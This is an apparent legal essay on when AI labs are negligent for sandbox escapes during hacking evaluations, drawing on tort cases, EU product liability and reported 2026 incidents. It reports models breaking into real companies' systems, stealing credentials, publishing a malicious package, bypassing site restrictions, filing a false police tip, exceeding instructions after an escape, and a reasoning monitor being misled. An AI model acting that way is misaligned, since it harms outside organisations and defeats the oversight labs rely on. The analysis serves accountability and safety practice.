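The Court of Appeal still held that neither Graham nor the hospital had been negligent. Lord Justice Denning warned, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." British anaesthetists first learned of the invisible cracks from a textbook published in 1951, and expert witnesses agreed that most competent anaesthetists in 1947 would not have known of the risk. The parties could find only one British paper on soaking ampoules, and it did not mention deep dye.

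Judge Hand reached the opposite result in *The T.J. Hooper*, where only one tug company supplied radios and he held that the others were too slow to do the same. Every tug owner knew about storms and had only to decide whether a radio was worth buying, whereas Graham thought his inspection caught every crack and so had no reason to think that dye would add anything. Somervell also contrasted Graham, who gained nothing by leaving out the dye, with a motorist who is late for an appointment and gains something by taking a risk. A lab that skips a check to finish its test sooner is more like the motorist.

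Denning thought that the men's injuries called for an explanation, and that the hospital had given one by bringing in leading specialists to trace the cause. A lab that claimed its failure was novel would have to do the same, because it could hardly show that a route was undiscoverable without knowing what the route was.

Denning also accepted that somebody at the hospital must have cracked the ampoules through carelessness. The hospital was still not liable, because the only loss anyone could have expected from knocking one was some wasted anaesthetic. Suppose an engineer carelessly let a disk fill up, and the full disk disabled the sandbox in a way nobody had known was possible. The lab would have been careless about the disk, but probably not liable for the escape.

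### Undiscoverable, discoverable and accepted dangers

A novel failure mode, in the sense that matters for negligence, is a way of failing that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed at the time of the decision. People also call a failure novel when they mean only that it had not happened before. A failure that is new in this looser sense could result from any of these:

- a danger that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge and methods of the time, like the invisible cracks
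- a danger that the lab did not know about but would have discovered by reasonable testing
- a danger that the lab knew about and accepted

Negligence law excuses a lab that failed to guard against an undiscoverable danger. If reasonable testing would have revealed the danger, a court treats the lab as though it had known. Whether accepting a known danger is careless depends on the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the risk it would prevent. In *Bolton v Stone*, the cricket club won even though it knew that balls sometimes reached the road.

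A lab that defends itself by saying its models are unpredictable is describing a danger it accepted. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and then told a jury it had been unable to reduce the risk. A sandboxed test is easier to defend than a release, since the lab has at least tried to keep the model away from outsiders. But if the lab knew it could not predict what its agents would do, it had a reason to use stronger containment.

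### The duty to investigate

Lord Justice Morris said in *Roe* that courts should judge conduct by the knowledge people had at the time or "ought reasonably to have" had. Ignorance therefore excuses a lab only if reasonable inquiry would not have revealed the risk, because otherwise labs could strengthen their defence by not investigating.

The court did not expect much research from Graham, a practising doctor who was following a more experienced colleague. A frontier lab is more like Ciba, which made the anaesthetic and used deep dye in its own work. The lab designs the model and the test, and experimenting on models is its business, so a court could reasonably expect it to look for dangers itself instead of waiting to read about them.

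Before a hacking test, for example, the lab could ask engineers to try to break out of the sandbox. It could also let the agents attack a copy of the sandbox with no outside connections and with dummy servers in place of the real ones. An escape from the copy would harm nobody and would show the engineers what to fix. It is uncertain whether a careful lab must take these steps, because norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, as Axios reported in August 2026.

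The size of the trial would matter too, because a lab that tried out its sandbox with 100 agents would learn very little about what 20,000 might do. Suppose each agent has an independent one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular way out. A trial with 100 agents would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing that route, while a trial with 3,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance. In the real test with 20,000 agents, at least one would almost certainly find it.

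The claimant must also show that the missing trial would have prevented the harm. In this example, a trial with about 700 agents would have had an even chance of finding the route, so the claimant would need to argue that a careful lab would have used more agents than that. Weil thinks claims against AI developers will often fail for lack of this proof, because models are so opaque that nobody can say what another round of testing would have changed.

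Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often accept weaker proof of causation once a claimant has strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a judge or jury may infer that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's crew noticed a sailor's absence more than five hours after he was last seen, and the captain chose not to attempt a rescue. The company had to pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved him.

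Proof should be easier in a containment case than Weil fears. An expert can rebuild the sandbox afterward, run the trial that the lab omitted and see whether the agents get out. The expert would have to give the agents no hint of the original escape route, so that hindsight doesn't affect the result.

### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

In European product liability law, article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive applies to products that companies first supply or use in the EU from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive with a similar defence still governs older products.

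The new defence depends on what was known both when the product first appeared and while the manufacturer still controlled it, which includes being able to supply software updates. A company that can still update its software therefore probably can't rely only on what experts knew on the day of release. Member states may also withdraw the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

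Most of what is known about the defence comes from rulings on the 1985 version. The United Kingdom's law defined it by what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. The European Court of Justice rejected the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), partly because no British court had misapplied the wording. But it agreed that the test was objective. The test depends on the most advanced knowledge in any field, regardless of what the industry usually does or what the producer knew.

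That knowledge must also have been accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, contrasted research in an international English-language journal with research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. On this reasoning, a security researcher's published paper would probably defeat the defence, but a rival lab's secret experiment would not.

Graham might well have failed this test if it had applied to him. American publications had mentioned colouring the liquid, and analytical chemists already used deep dye. The chemists' use of dye suggests, but does not prove, that someone outside British medicine understood that inspection could miss a leak. A negligence court could excuse Graham for not knowing what chemists knew, but the European test makes no exception for knowledge from outside a person's profession.

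In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001), 114 people sued after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the infection, but when most of the claimants caught it, nobody could screen for it. The claimants relied on product liability instead of negligence and won. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that the defence failed because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the defect in an individual product. Mr Justice Burton thought that a producer could use the defence only until the general problem came to light.

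That reasoning might abolish the defence if applied literally to software, because everyone knows that programs contain undiscovered flaws. A court would more likely ask whether experts knew about this type of flaw. As with foreseeability, the answer would depend on how broadly the court described the flaw. Burton was a single English trial judge interpreting the older directive, so his ruling does not settle how EU courts will apply the new defence to software.

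Unreleased models mostly fall outside the directive. According to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), the definition of a manufacturer includes AI providers and companies that make products solely for their own use. But a manufacturer is exempt if it has neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. Placing a product on the market means supplying it to others. Putting it into service means using it in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, before anyone has supplied it there.

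A lab that tests an unreleased model on American servers has done neither, even if the agents break into a computer in Paris. If the lab ran the test in Dublin, a claimant could argue that the test was a commercial use, and the lab would reply that it was still finding out whether the model was fit to use. No court has decided the question because the directive is too new.

Even if the directive covered the test, only individuals could claim, and not for property they used exclusively for work or data they used professionally. The directive may therefore matter more to a company that sells sandbox software. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to prevent it when deciding whether the product was defective. If an escaped agent destroyed someone's family photographs, that person might sue the seller, who could then try to prove that nobody could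 have discovered the flaw.

### Four questions for a court

In a negligence claim, a court could separate novel failures from careless ones by asking these questions in order:

1. Was the general danger known?
2. Would reasonable testing have revealed this route?
3. Would an ordinary precaution have stopped or shortened the event, whatever the route?
4. Did the lab record its choice and its reasons at the time?

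No court has adopted this list, but it follows from the rules on foreseeability, inquiry and precautions.

In a hacking test, the general danger is almost always known, because it is the reason for the sandbox. It would be harder to prove that the danger was known if a lab were testing a model that sorted recipes and it unexpectedly attacked a supermarket's website. If nobody knew that such models could hack, and reasonable testing would not have shown it, the lab had no reason to contain the model and the claim should fail.

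If reasonable testing would have revealed the route, the failure was not novel, and the lab has to justify leaving the route open. If not, the lab was not careless to miss it, but may still have been careless to rely on a single barrier. A second barrier, tight limits on access, an alert that somebody reads and a quick way to stop the run all offer some protection against routes that nobody has thought of. Some of these precautions only shorten an attack, so a lab that omitted them might be liable for part of the damage.

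Negligence law does not normally require a written record, and good records do not excuse a bad decision. But records can serve as evidence, particularly of whether the lab weighed a danger or ignored it. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which found that Japan's system for governing nuclear power had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind a show of formal compliance. They recommend that AI developers document the risks they trade off and their reasons.

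Kierans and colleagues also report that judges, lawyers and insurers told researchers that thorough records of this kind could significantly reduce a nuclear company's exposure to liability. That is informed opinion about another industry, not data on how often companies with such records win cases. A short note explaining why an engineer had rejected a stronger precaution would prove more than a completed checklist.

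### Four invented failures

In each of these invented failures, a lab is testing agents on hacking tasks, and the victims suffer losses of a kind that negligence law compensates.

- The processor flaw: A lab rents machines in a data centre that other companies also use. An agent exploits a processor flaw that years of work by the manufacturer and outside specialists had missed, and deletes another company's files. An alarm sounds, and the engineer on duty stops the run within four minutes.
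- The fetch command: Agents can download software only through one server. According to its manual, the server will fetch any web address on request, but nobody at the lab has read that page or tried the command. An agent uses it to reach the internet and wrecks a charity's website.
- The unread alert: At 6 pm on a Friday, agents escape through an unknown flaw in well-tested isolation software. Ten minutes later, an automatic alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends. The agents damage a law firm's servers at 6.15 pm and a hospital's on Sunday.
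- The open code site: A lab lets its agents use a public website for sharing code because their tasks require it. Its engineers have noted that an agent might damage other people's projects there. One does, and the repairs cost $1 million.

| Failure | General danger known? | Would testing have revealed the route? | Did the lab omit an ordinary precaution? | Reasons recorded? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
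| Processor flaw | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes | Not negligent |
| Fetch command | Yes | Yes | Yes, a list of permitted addresses | No | Negligent |
| Unread alert | Yes | No | Yes, someone to answer alerts | No | Negligent only for the delay |
| Open code site | Yes | The lab already knew | Depends on the cost | Yes | Depends on the lab's estimates |

The company that lost its files to the processor flaw would say that the lab should have rented machines nobody else was using, which would have kept the agent away from the company's files whatever the flaw. Suppose the lab's records show that separate machines would have added $2 million to the cost of the test, and that the lab relied on an alarm and an engineer instead. If the danger from sharing processors had seemed remote, the lab's choice was probably reasonable.

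The lab that overlooked the fetch command would have a much weaker defence. It could truthfully say that no agent had ever escaped in this way, but an engineer would have found the route by reading the manual for an hour. Hindsight is also less of a worry, because the engineer could have found the problem there without knowing about the escape.

In the example of the unread alert, the escape was novel, but the slow detection was a familiar kind of failure. Even without knowing about the particular software flaw, anyone could see that an alert is useless if it goes to an empty office. Suppose an engineer on call would have stopped the agents by 6.40 pm. The law firm could not recover for the damage at 6.15, because it would have happened anyway, but it could claim for any further damage the agents did after 6.40. The hospital could recover its whole loss, because the agents would never have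 reached it.

Suppose the lab's engineers had estimated a one in 500 chance of $1 million in damage to the open code site, for an expected loss of $2,000. Copying the necessary software into the sandbox would have cost $40,000. The lab could reasonably accept that risk, and it might win even though it had predicted exactly what happened. To prove that copying was required, the claimant would have to show that a careful lab would have put the chance above one in 25. The claimant might do better to argue that the agents should have had read-only access to the site. If that would have been enough for their tasks and cost almost nothing, the lab would probably lose even on its own estimate.

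The record could also count against the lab. If the engineers had estimated the chance at one in ten, the expected loss would have been $100,000, well above the cost of copying the software. Their note would then be the claimant's best evidence, and perhaps grounds for punitive damages.

### Whether every failure looks preventable

A defender of the labs might object that the question about general precautions almost eliminates the excuse for novel failures. After any escape, somebody can say that one more barrier or a faster alarm would have helped. If that were enough to prove negligence, labs would in effect be strictly liable. Denning had a similar worry about medicine. He said that if hospitals had to pay whenever something went wrong, doctors would think more about their own safety than about their patients.

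*Roe* makes this objection hard to dismiss, because deep dye was a general precaution. It would have exposed a leak through any crack, visible or not, and Graham knew a leak could be disastrous. If the judges had asked only whether some easy precaution would have worked regardless of how the leak occurred, he might have lost. He won because deep dye was not ordinary practice for British anaesthetists and because he had good reason to think his inspection was enough.

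A lab testing hacking agents can seldom say the same about its sandbox. Engineers expect software to contain flaws they have not found, so the lab has reason to add a second line of defence before anything goes wrong. General precautions can also be better value than specific ones. Suppose a sandbox has 50 possible ways out, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to an escape, and an escape would cost outsiders $10 million. Closing one route would save an expected $10,000. An alarm that halved the damage from an escape by any route would save nearly $250,000.

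Courts can still set a limit by requiring that the precaution was ordinary. The claimant should have to name one that engineers already used or recommended for comparable systems, and show that it was worth its cost given all the routes the agents might have taken. Once a lab had two independent barriers and somebody ready to answer an alert, many further barriers would not be worth their cost. In the processor example, the claimant can easily show that separate machines would have worked, but not that they were worth $2 million.

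Jurors would still know about the escape when they decided what was ordinary. The study of German judges is somewhat reassuring because knowing the outcome had no significant effect on how foreseeable they thought some harm was. But the researchers did not ask them about precautions, and a juror who has just heard how the agents got out may think almost any extra barrier was ordinary.

The limit need not favour labs just because AI testing has few customs of its own. Courts could look to computer security, where round-the-clock monitoring was common long before anyone tested AI agents. Calo told Axios that negligence law had already pushed companies towards stronger testing and controls in that field.

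## What a first incident changes

Suppose the lab in the processor example ran the same test on the same shared machines a month later, and another agent escaped through the same flaw. The lab could no longer say that nobody had known about the flaw. Its legal duty would still be to take reasonable care. But reasonable care depends on the risk the lab knew or should have known about, and after the first escape it would have good reason to think the risk was larger than it had believed. Lawyers call this kind of information "notice".

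### The invented example, a second time

In the earlier Hand formula example, stronger isolation was not worth its $5 million cost because it cut the chance of a $200 million loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which reduced the expected loss by only $3 million.

Suppose containment fails, and the lab must then estimate a 6 per cent chance of failure in its next test. The same isolation would cut that to 1.5 per cent, saving an expected $9 million. It still costs $5 million, so the lab would be negligent to run the next test without it. The engineer on call, who removes 15 per cent of whatever risk remains, also becomes better value.

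| Added precaution | Cost | Expected saving before the incident | Expected saving after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation | $5 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| Engineer on call, existing isolation | $200,000 | $600,000 | $1.8 million |
| Engineer on call, stronger isolation | $200,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |

Before the incident, the lab needed only the engineer. Now it needs both.

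A single failure can triple a lab's estimate of the risk that its sandbox will fail in a test, if the lab was unsure how good the sandbox was. Suppose the lab thought there was an 8 in 9 chance that the sandbox was sound and would fail in 1 per cent of tests, and a 1 in 9 chance that it was weak and would fail in 10 per cent. Its estimate of the average risk would be 2 per cent. A weak sandbox is ten times as likely to fail, so after a failure Bayes' rule raises the chance that the sandbox is weak to 5 in 9, which raises the average risk to 6 per cent. A lab that had run hundreds of similar tests without a failure would have less reason to raise its estimate.

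Repairs can lower the risk estimate again. If the lab found the weakness, fixed it for $300,000 and had good grounds for putting the remaining risk at 1 per cent, the isolation would save only $1.5 million and the formula would not require it. So a careful lab's first duty to outsiders after an incident is to investigate. Closing the route the agents used may not be enough, because a sandbox with one overlooked weakness may well have others.

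Hindsight is less of a problem in a second case. The lab could have used the first escape to revise its estimate of the risk before the second test, so a juror who relies on that escape is judging the lab by something it could have known.

### Dogs, car parks and ampoules

The law on animals gives the most weight to earlier trouble. Under section 23 of the Restatement (Third), an owner who knows or has reason to know that an animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind is strictly liable for the physical harm those tendencies cause. An owner who has seen a dog lunge at visitors has notice before it bites anyone, and an owner without notice must still take reasonable care, so the rule does not give every dog the "one free bite" that people sometimes say it does. Some states, including California, also have statutes that make owners liable for the first bite.

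Treating AI models like dogs would make a lab liable for the harm from a second escape however careful it had been, but the comparison is poor. Section 23 concerns tendencies that are unusual for the kind of animal, and in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got into outsiders' systems during tests. If the tendency is common to all models, they are more like tigers, whose owners are strictly liable from the start under section 22. Treating models like tigers leads back to the general argument for strict liability, which courts are unlikely to accept. The comparison with dogs is also poor because a dog's owner knows which animal bit, while a containment failure may be due to a fault in the sandbox, and the lab may be using a different model by the next test.

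California's courts have considered earlier incidents mostly in claims against businesses over criminal attacks on their premises. In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), the Supreme Court of California allowed a doctor to argue that an attack at a hospital was foreseeable in all the circumstances, even without similar attacks before it. The court objected that if earlier attacks were required, the first victim would always lose. It retreated from that position in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), where a shop employee who had been raped at work by an intruder argued that the shopping centre should have had guards. The court replied that guards are expensive and that nobody knows how many are enough. A business therefore has to hire them only if violence is highly foreseeable, which a claimant can rarely prove without similar earlier crimes on the premises.

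The Supreme Court of California's *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005) explains how the two decisions fit together. The more burdensome a precaution is, the more foreseeable the crime must be before a business has a duty to take it. A bar's head of security saw a group of men staring at a customer, Michael Delgado, and expected a fight, so he asked Delgado to leave. The men followed Delgado into the car park, where a dozen or more others joined them, and they fractured his skull. The bar had no duty to provide guards, because there had been only a few earlier scuffles there. But its head of security had expected this fight, so the court held that the bar had to take simple steps to protect Delgado, such as trying to stop the men from following him or checking that the guard outside was at his post.

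This sliding scale gives roughly the same answers as the invented example. Without an earlier incident, a lab has to take easy precautions, such as checking that the internet connection is really off. After one, it may have to take expensive ones. But the California cases are in one respect too lenient to serve as a model for labs. The court has even treated monitoring cameras already installed in a garage as a serious burden. Those cases concern crimes by strangers, which the law does not ordinarily require anyone to prevent, whereas a lab creates the danger itself by telling its agents to hack.

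*Roe v Minister of Health*, the case of the invisible cracks, shows that a publication can serve as the warning. After the 1951 textbook described the cracks, an anaesthetist who went on soaking ampoules in colourless phenol would probably have been negligent, even at a hospital that had never had an accident. Denning said that hospitals which continued the practice after that warning could not complain if a court found against them. But they would not have become strictly liable for spinal injections. A patient paralysed in 1952 by some other undiscoverable danger would have lost, as Roe did. This rule is the best guide for AI labs because it makes them act on what an incident reveals without making them strictly liable for every other danger.

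### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI disclosed its models' escape on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which versions of Anthropic's model Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Each time, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, had left the connection open.

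In one of the incidents, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company in four separate runs, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In another, it published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

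In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Meta had a similar failure. The Independent Tribune article *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access.

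Being the first incident of its kind would not give a lab much of a defence. The Claude models already had an open route to the internet, so they did not have to defeat any isolation. As with the fetch command in the earlier example, somebody could have found the problem by checking the connection. Anthropic wrote that careful checks of every route to the internet, or real-time monitoring, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic had also relied on Irregular's environment, and a court would have to decide how much checking of a specialist contractor was reasonable before either company knew of a failure. It is much easier to decide how much checking is reasonable after July.

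### How similar the earlier incident must be

Anthropic emphasises that its incidents differed from OpenAI's because Claude used an open connection, while OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw. Whether that difference matters depends on the precaution in dispute. An open connection at one lab gives other labs good reason to check their own connections, but little warning of hidden flaws in their isolation software. Both kinds of failure show that agents can attack outsiders for hours or days without anyone at the lab realising, so either one puts labs on notice that monitoring needs attention.

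California's cases have moved towards this approach. Advocate Magazine's *Third-party criminal activity and premises liability* describes a claim over a shooting in a restaurant where there had been violence before. The court in effect required an earlier argument in which one customer threatened another, left and came back to commit murder. In *Delgado*, a lower court similarly looked for an earlier "coordinated gang attack". The Supreme Court of California rejected that requirement, holding that earlier crimes must be similar but need not be nearly identical. It cited with approval a case about a racist attack at a petrol station, in which a history of violent crime was enough even though none of the earlier crimes had been racist.

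Judges also apply a similarity test when they decide whether jurors may hear about an earlier accident. Plaintiff Magazine's *Notice in premises-liability actions* explains that a claimant can use an earlier accident to prove notice if it happened in the same or similar circumstances. A lab would want the judge to compare models, software and tasks in detail, while a claimant would say any unauthorised contact with the outside world was similar enough. A fair judge could ask whether the earlier event would have led a careful lab to consider the precaution the claimant says was missing.

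Near misses meet that test as easily as disasters do. Nobody can sue over an escape that harmed no one, but it reveals the same weakness. If one escape in four does damage, a lab that waits for damage before acting will on average ignore three escapes first. One near miss was already public in April 2026. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that a model told to break out of a sandbox succeeded, then went beyond its instructions and posted details of what it had done on public websites. Because researchers had asked for the escape, the episode was weak evidence that models would break out unprompted, but much better evidence that they could break out and that one might exceed its instructions.

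### Whose incidents count

A lab has notice of its own incidents once it knows about them, and it may also have notice of incidents it has not discovered. A California appeal decision, available on the legal website FindLaw, held that a restaurant had "constructive notice" of earlier assaults, meaning that the law treated it as knowing what it should have known. The same reasoning could apply to the January incident, because the evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts for about seven months before anyone identified it. If victims of the later incidents had sued over the same open connection, they could have argued that a careful lab would have read the January records by April. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. That might have been reasonable when nobody expected to find a break-in, but a lab that still reads only a sample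 has to explain why, because otherwise it would benefit from not looking.

Other companies' incidents count too, though usually for less. In *Ann M.*, the court suggested in a footnote that violent crime at a very similar business next door might be enough to put a landlord on notice. Another AI lab's incident matters if the two labs run similar tests in similar sandboxes, wherever they are located. In the invented example, suppose another lab's failure would justify raising the estimate from 2 to 6 per cent if the two sandboxes were alike, and would justify no change otherwise. A one-in-four chance that they are alike raises the estimate to 3 per cent, which is still too low to justify buying the $5 million isolation. The isolation becomes worth buying once that chance exceeds one in three. A lab that shares a contractor with the one that failed should assume that the chance is high. After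 Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, any other client of Irregular had an obvious reason to check its own environments.

By the autumn, the general danger was common knowledge in the industry. Besides the companies' incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The Independent Tribune notes that if such breaches become more frequent, claimants could more easily argue that they were foreseeable. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that further disclosures in October prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. A lab that ran hacking agents after that could hardly claim it had not known that containment can fail.

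After one lab's containment fails, a competitor could still say that it had not known how the failure happened. Companies leave details out of public reports, often to protect the victims, so a competitor learns less from an incident than the lab that had it. The incident therefore gives the rest of the industry the strongest notice about general precautions, such as checking connections and watching runs as they happen.

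An AI lab is unlikely to succeed by arguing that it responded as quickly as its competitors, for the same reasons that the labs' customs are weak evidence generally. If every lab ignored the events of July, a court could follow *The T.J. Hooper* and find that the whole industry had been too slow. The defence can work for blood banks, because the California Court of Appeal (1993) treated the prevention of AIDS transmission as a matter of professional care. A claimant therefore had to show that a blood bank had done less than other blood banks ordinarily did.

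### How long a lab has to respond

English law gives an ordinary professional some time to learn about a new danger. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), a patient lost the use of an arm because of how it was positioned during an operation. A medical journal had warned of this risk about six months earlier, but the anaesthetist had not read the article, and the Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent. A frontier lab has much less excuse for missing news about its main competitors, especially news that was in the newspapers for weeks.

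Anthropic's response shows how fast a lab can move. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations, though it had not reached one of them by 30 July. The two it reached had not noticed the attacks. A victim that does not know about a break-in cannot replace its passwords, so a lab that knew and kept quiet could be liable for the additional damage.

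Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. During the pause, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person, and it moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to commit to keeping the internet off by default, verifying this before every evaluation, and having the model try to break out under supervision before the real test starts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed or paused some of their work, but neither was stopping.

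These dates suggest that reasonable care has two deadlines, one for pausing the test, which a lab can do within a day, and one for a proper repair, which may take weeks. In the meantime, the lab should not keep testing as before. In the invented example, the $5 million price of the isolation already includes the cost of delay, so if the isolation is worth that price, it is worth the wait. A lab with an urgent reason to test sooner could run a smaller test or use weaker agents.

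The first round of changes did not catch everything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the break-ins and said they had minimal effects. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

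One of the actions was a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police complained they had heard nothing for months. A break-in hardly gives specific notice of a false police tip, but both depend on a model having access to real websites during a test, and cutting that access protects against both.

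### Later repairs as evidence

American courts generally would not let a victim of one of the earlier break-ins show a jury this list of changes to argue that Anthropic should have made them sooner. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using later safety measures to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code has a similar rule for negligence and other culpable conduct.

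The first reason is that a repair proves little about what was reasonable before the accident. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California traced this view to an 1891 case that treated later repairs as completely irrelevant to earlier negligence. An English judge, Baron Bramwell, had made the same point in 1869, when he refused to hold that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The rule guards against hindsight bias. The second reason is that a company might put off repairs if it expected them to count against it.

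*Ault* also shows that the rule has limits. After a crash, a manufacturer changed the metal in a vehicle's gear box from aluminium to malleable iron. The court held that the claimant could tell the jury about the change because section 1151 does not apply to strict product liability, where negligence is not the issue. The federal rule does cover product defects, so the result can depend on which court hears the case.

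In a negligence claim, whether an exception applies depends on what the claimant wants to prove with the evidence. If a lab said real-time monitoring had been impractical in July, the claimant could show that the lab had it working by the end of August. If a lab and its contractor each said the other controlled the network settings, evidence of who changed them afterwards could help show who had control. A claimant can sometimes also use a repair to contradict a witness, but judges keep this exception narrow because otherwise almost any defence of the old system would make evidence of the repair admissible. Most federal courts do not apply the rule to repairs made by somebody other than the defendant. Hugging Face could therefore try to use Anthropic's changes against OpenAI, but those changes would mainly show what was technically possible.

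Many federal courts also distinguish a repair from the investigation that led to it. On that view, a judge could exclude evidence of Anthropic's new monitor but admit its published statement that several measures could have prevented the incidents. This makes publishing a candid report riskier than making a repair quietly. A court worried about discouraging such reports could exclude the passages that recommend changes and let the jury hear the facts.

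For a lab that has already had one failure, the rule's most important limit is that it protects only measures taken after the injury at issue in the lawsuit. Suppose a lab hardens its sandbox after a failure in July, drops the new precautions in November to save time, and has a second failure in December. The victim of the December failure can tell the jury about the July repairs, because the lab made them before the victim was injured. The repairs would show that the lab knew of the danger and had a practical way to reduce it.

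### Recklessness and punitive damages

A lab that continues after notice of a risk is not always reckless. Under section 2 of the Restatement (Third), to be reckless the lab must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position. The precaution must also be so small a burden compared with the risk that failing to take it shows indifference. A first incident usually establishes the knowledge, which is why California's accusation that OpenAI had earlier warnings matters, but the claimant must still prove indifference.

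In the invented example, a lab that repeated its test without the $5 million isolation would be negligent but probably not reckless, because the expected saving is only 1.8 times the cost and the lab might honestly have miscalculated. Going without the engineer is worse, because $200,000 would have saved $1.8 million, nine times as much. A lab would have almost no excuse for leaving open the connection its agents had used last time, when closing it would take an hour.

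What a lab learns about its models can also make the risk obvious. Anthropic re-created one of its incidents in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply to the real world. Even so, a lab with such results could not plausibly justify leaving the internet connected by pointing to the newer models' better behaviour. Anthropic also found that a monitor reading the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. A lab that knew this and still relied on such a monitor alone would be knowingly taking a risk.

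Recklessness can lead to punitive damages. In California, the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's rights or safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, a director or a manager with real authority over policy must also be at fault. An engineer who ignored an alert would therefore not normally expose the lab to punitive damages, but an executive who read the report on the first failure and approved the next test unchanged might well.

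The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A company that proved $10 million in recoverable losses could therefore hope for at most $90 million more, and courts often allow much less. English courts rarely award punitive damages for negligence, so a second failure there would mainly make breach easier to prove.

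## California's case against OpenAI as a test of the standard

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack and other incidents in which its agents had got into outside systems. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack. Bonta brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. He doesn't plead negligence, though much of what he alleges would fit a negligence claim, including weak containment, missed warnings and poor monitoring.

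### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the victim does not have to be a competitor. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even unintentionally. California's courts disagree about what "unfair" means, but under one common test the judge weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

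Bonta alleges all three kinds of practice, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026). He claims that OpenAI acted unlawfully by creating a public nuisance, and unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. The alleged fraudulent practices include misleading statements about safety and the agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials to enter other people's systems.

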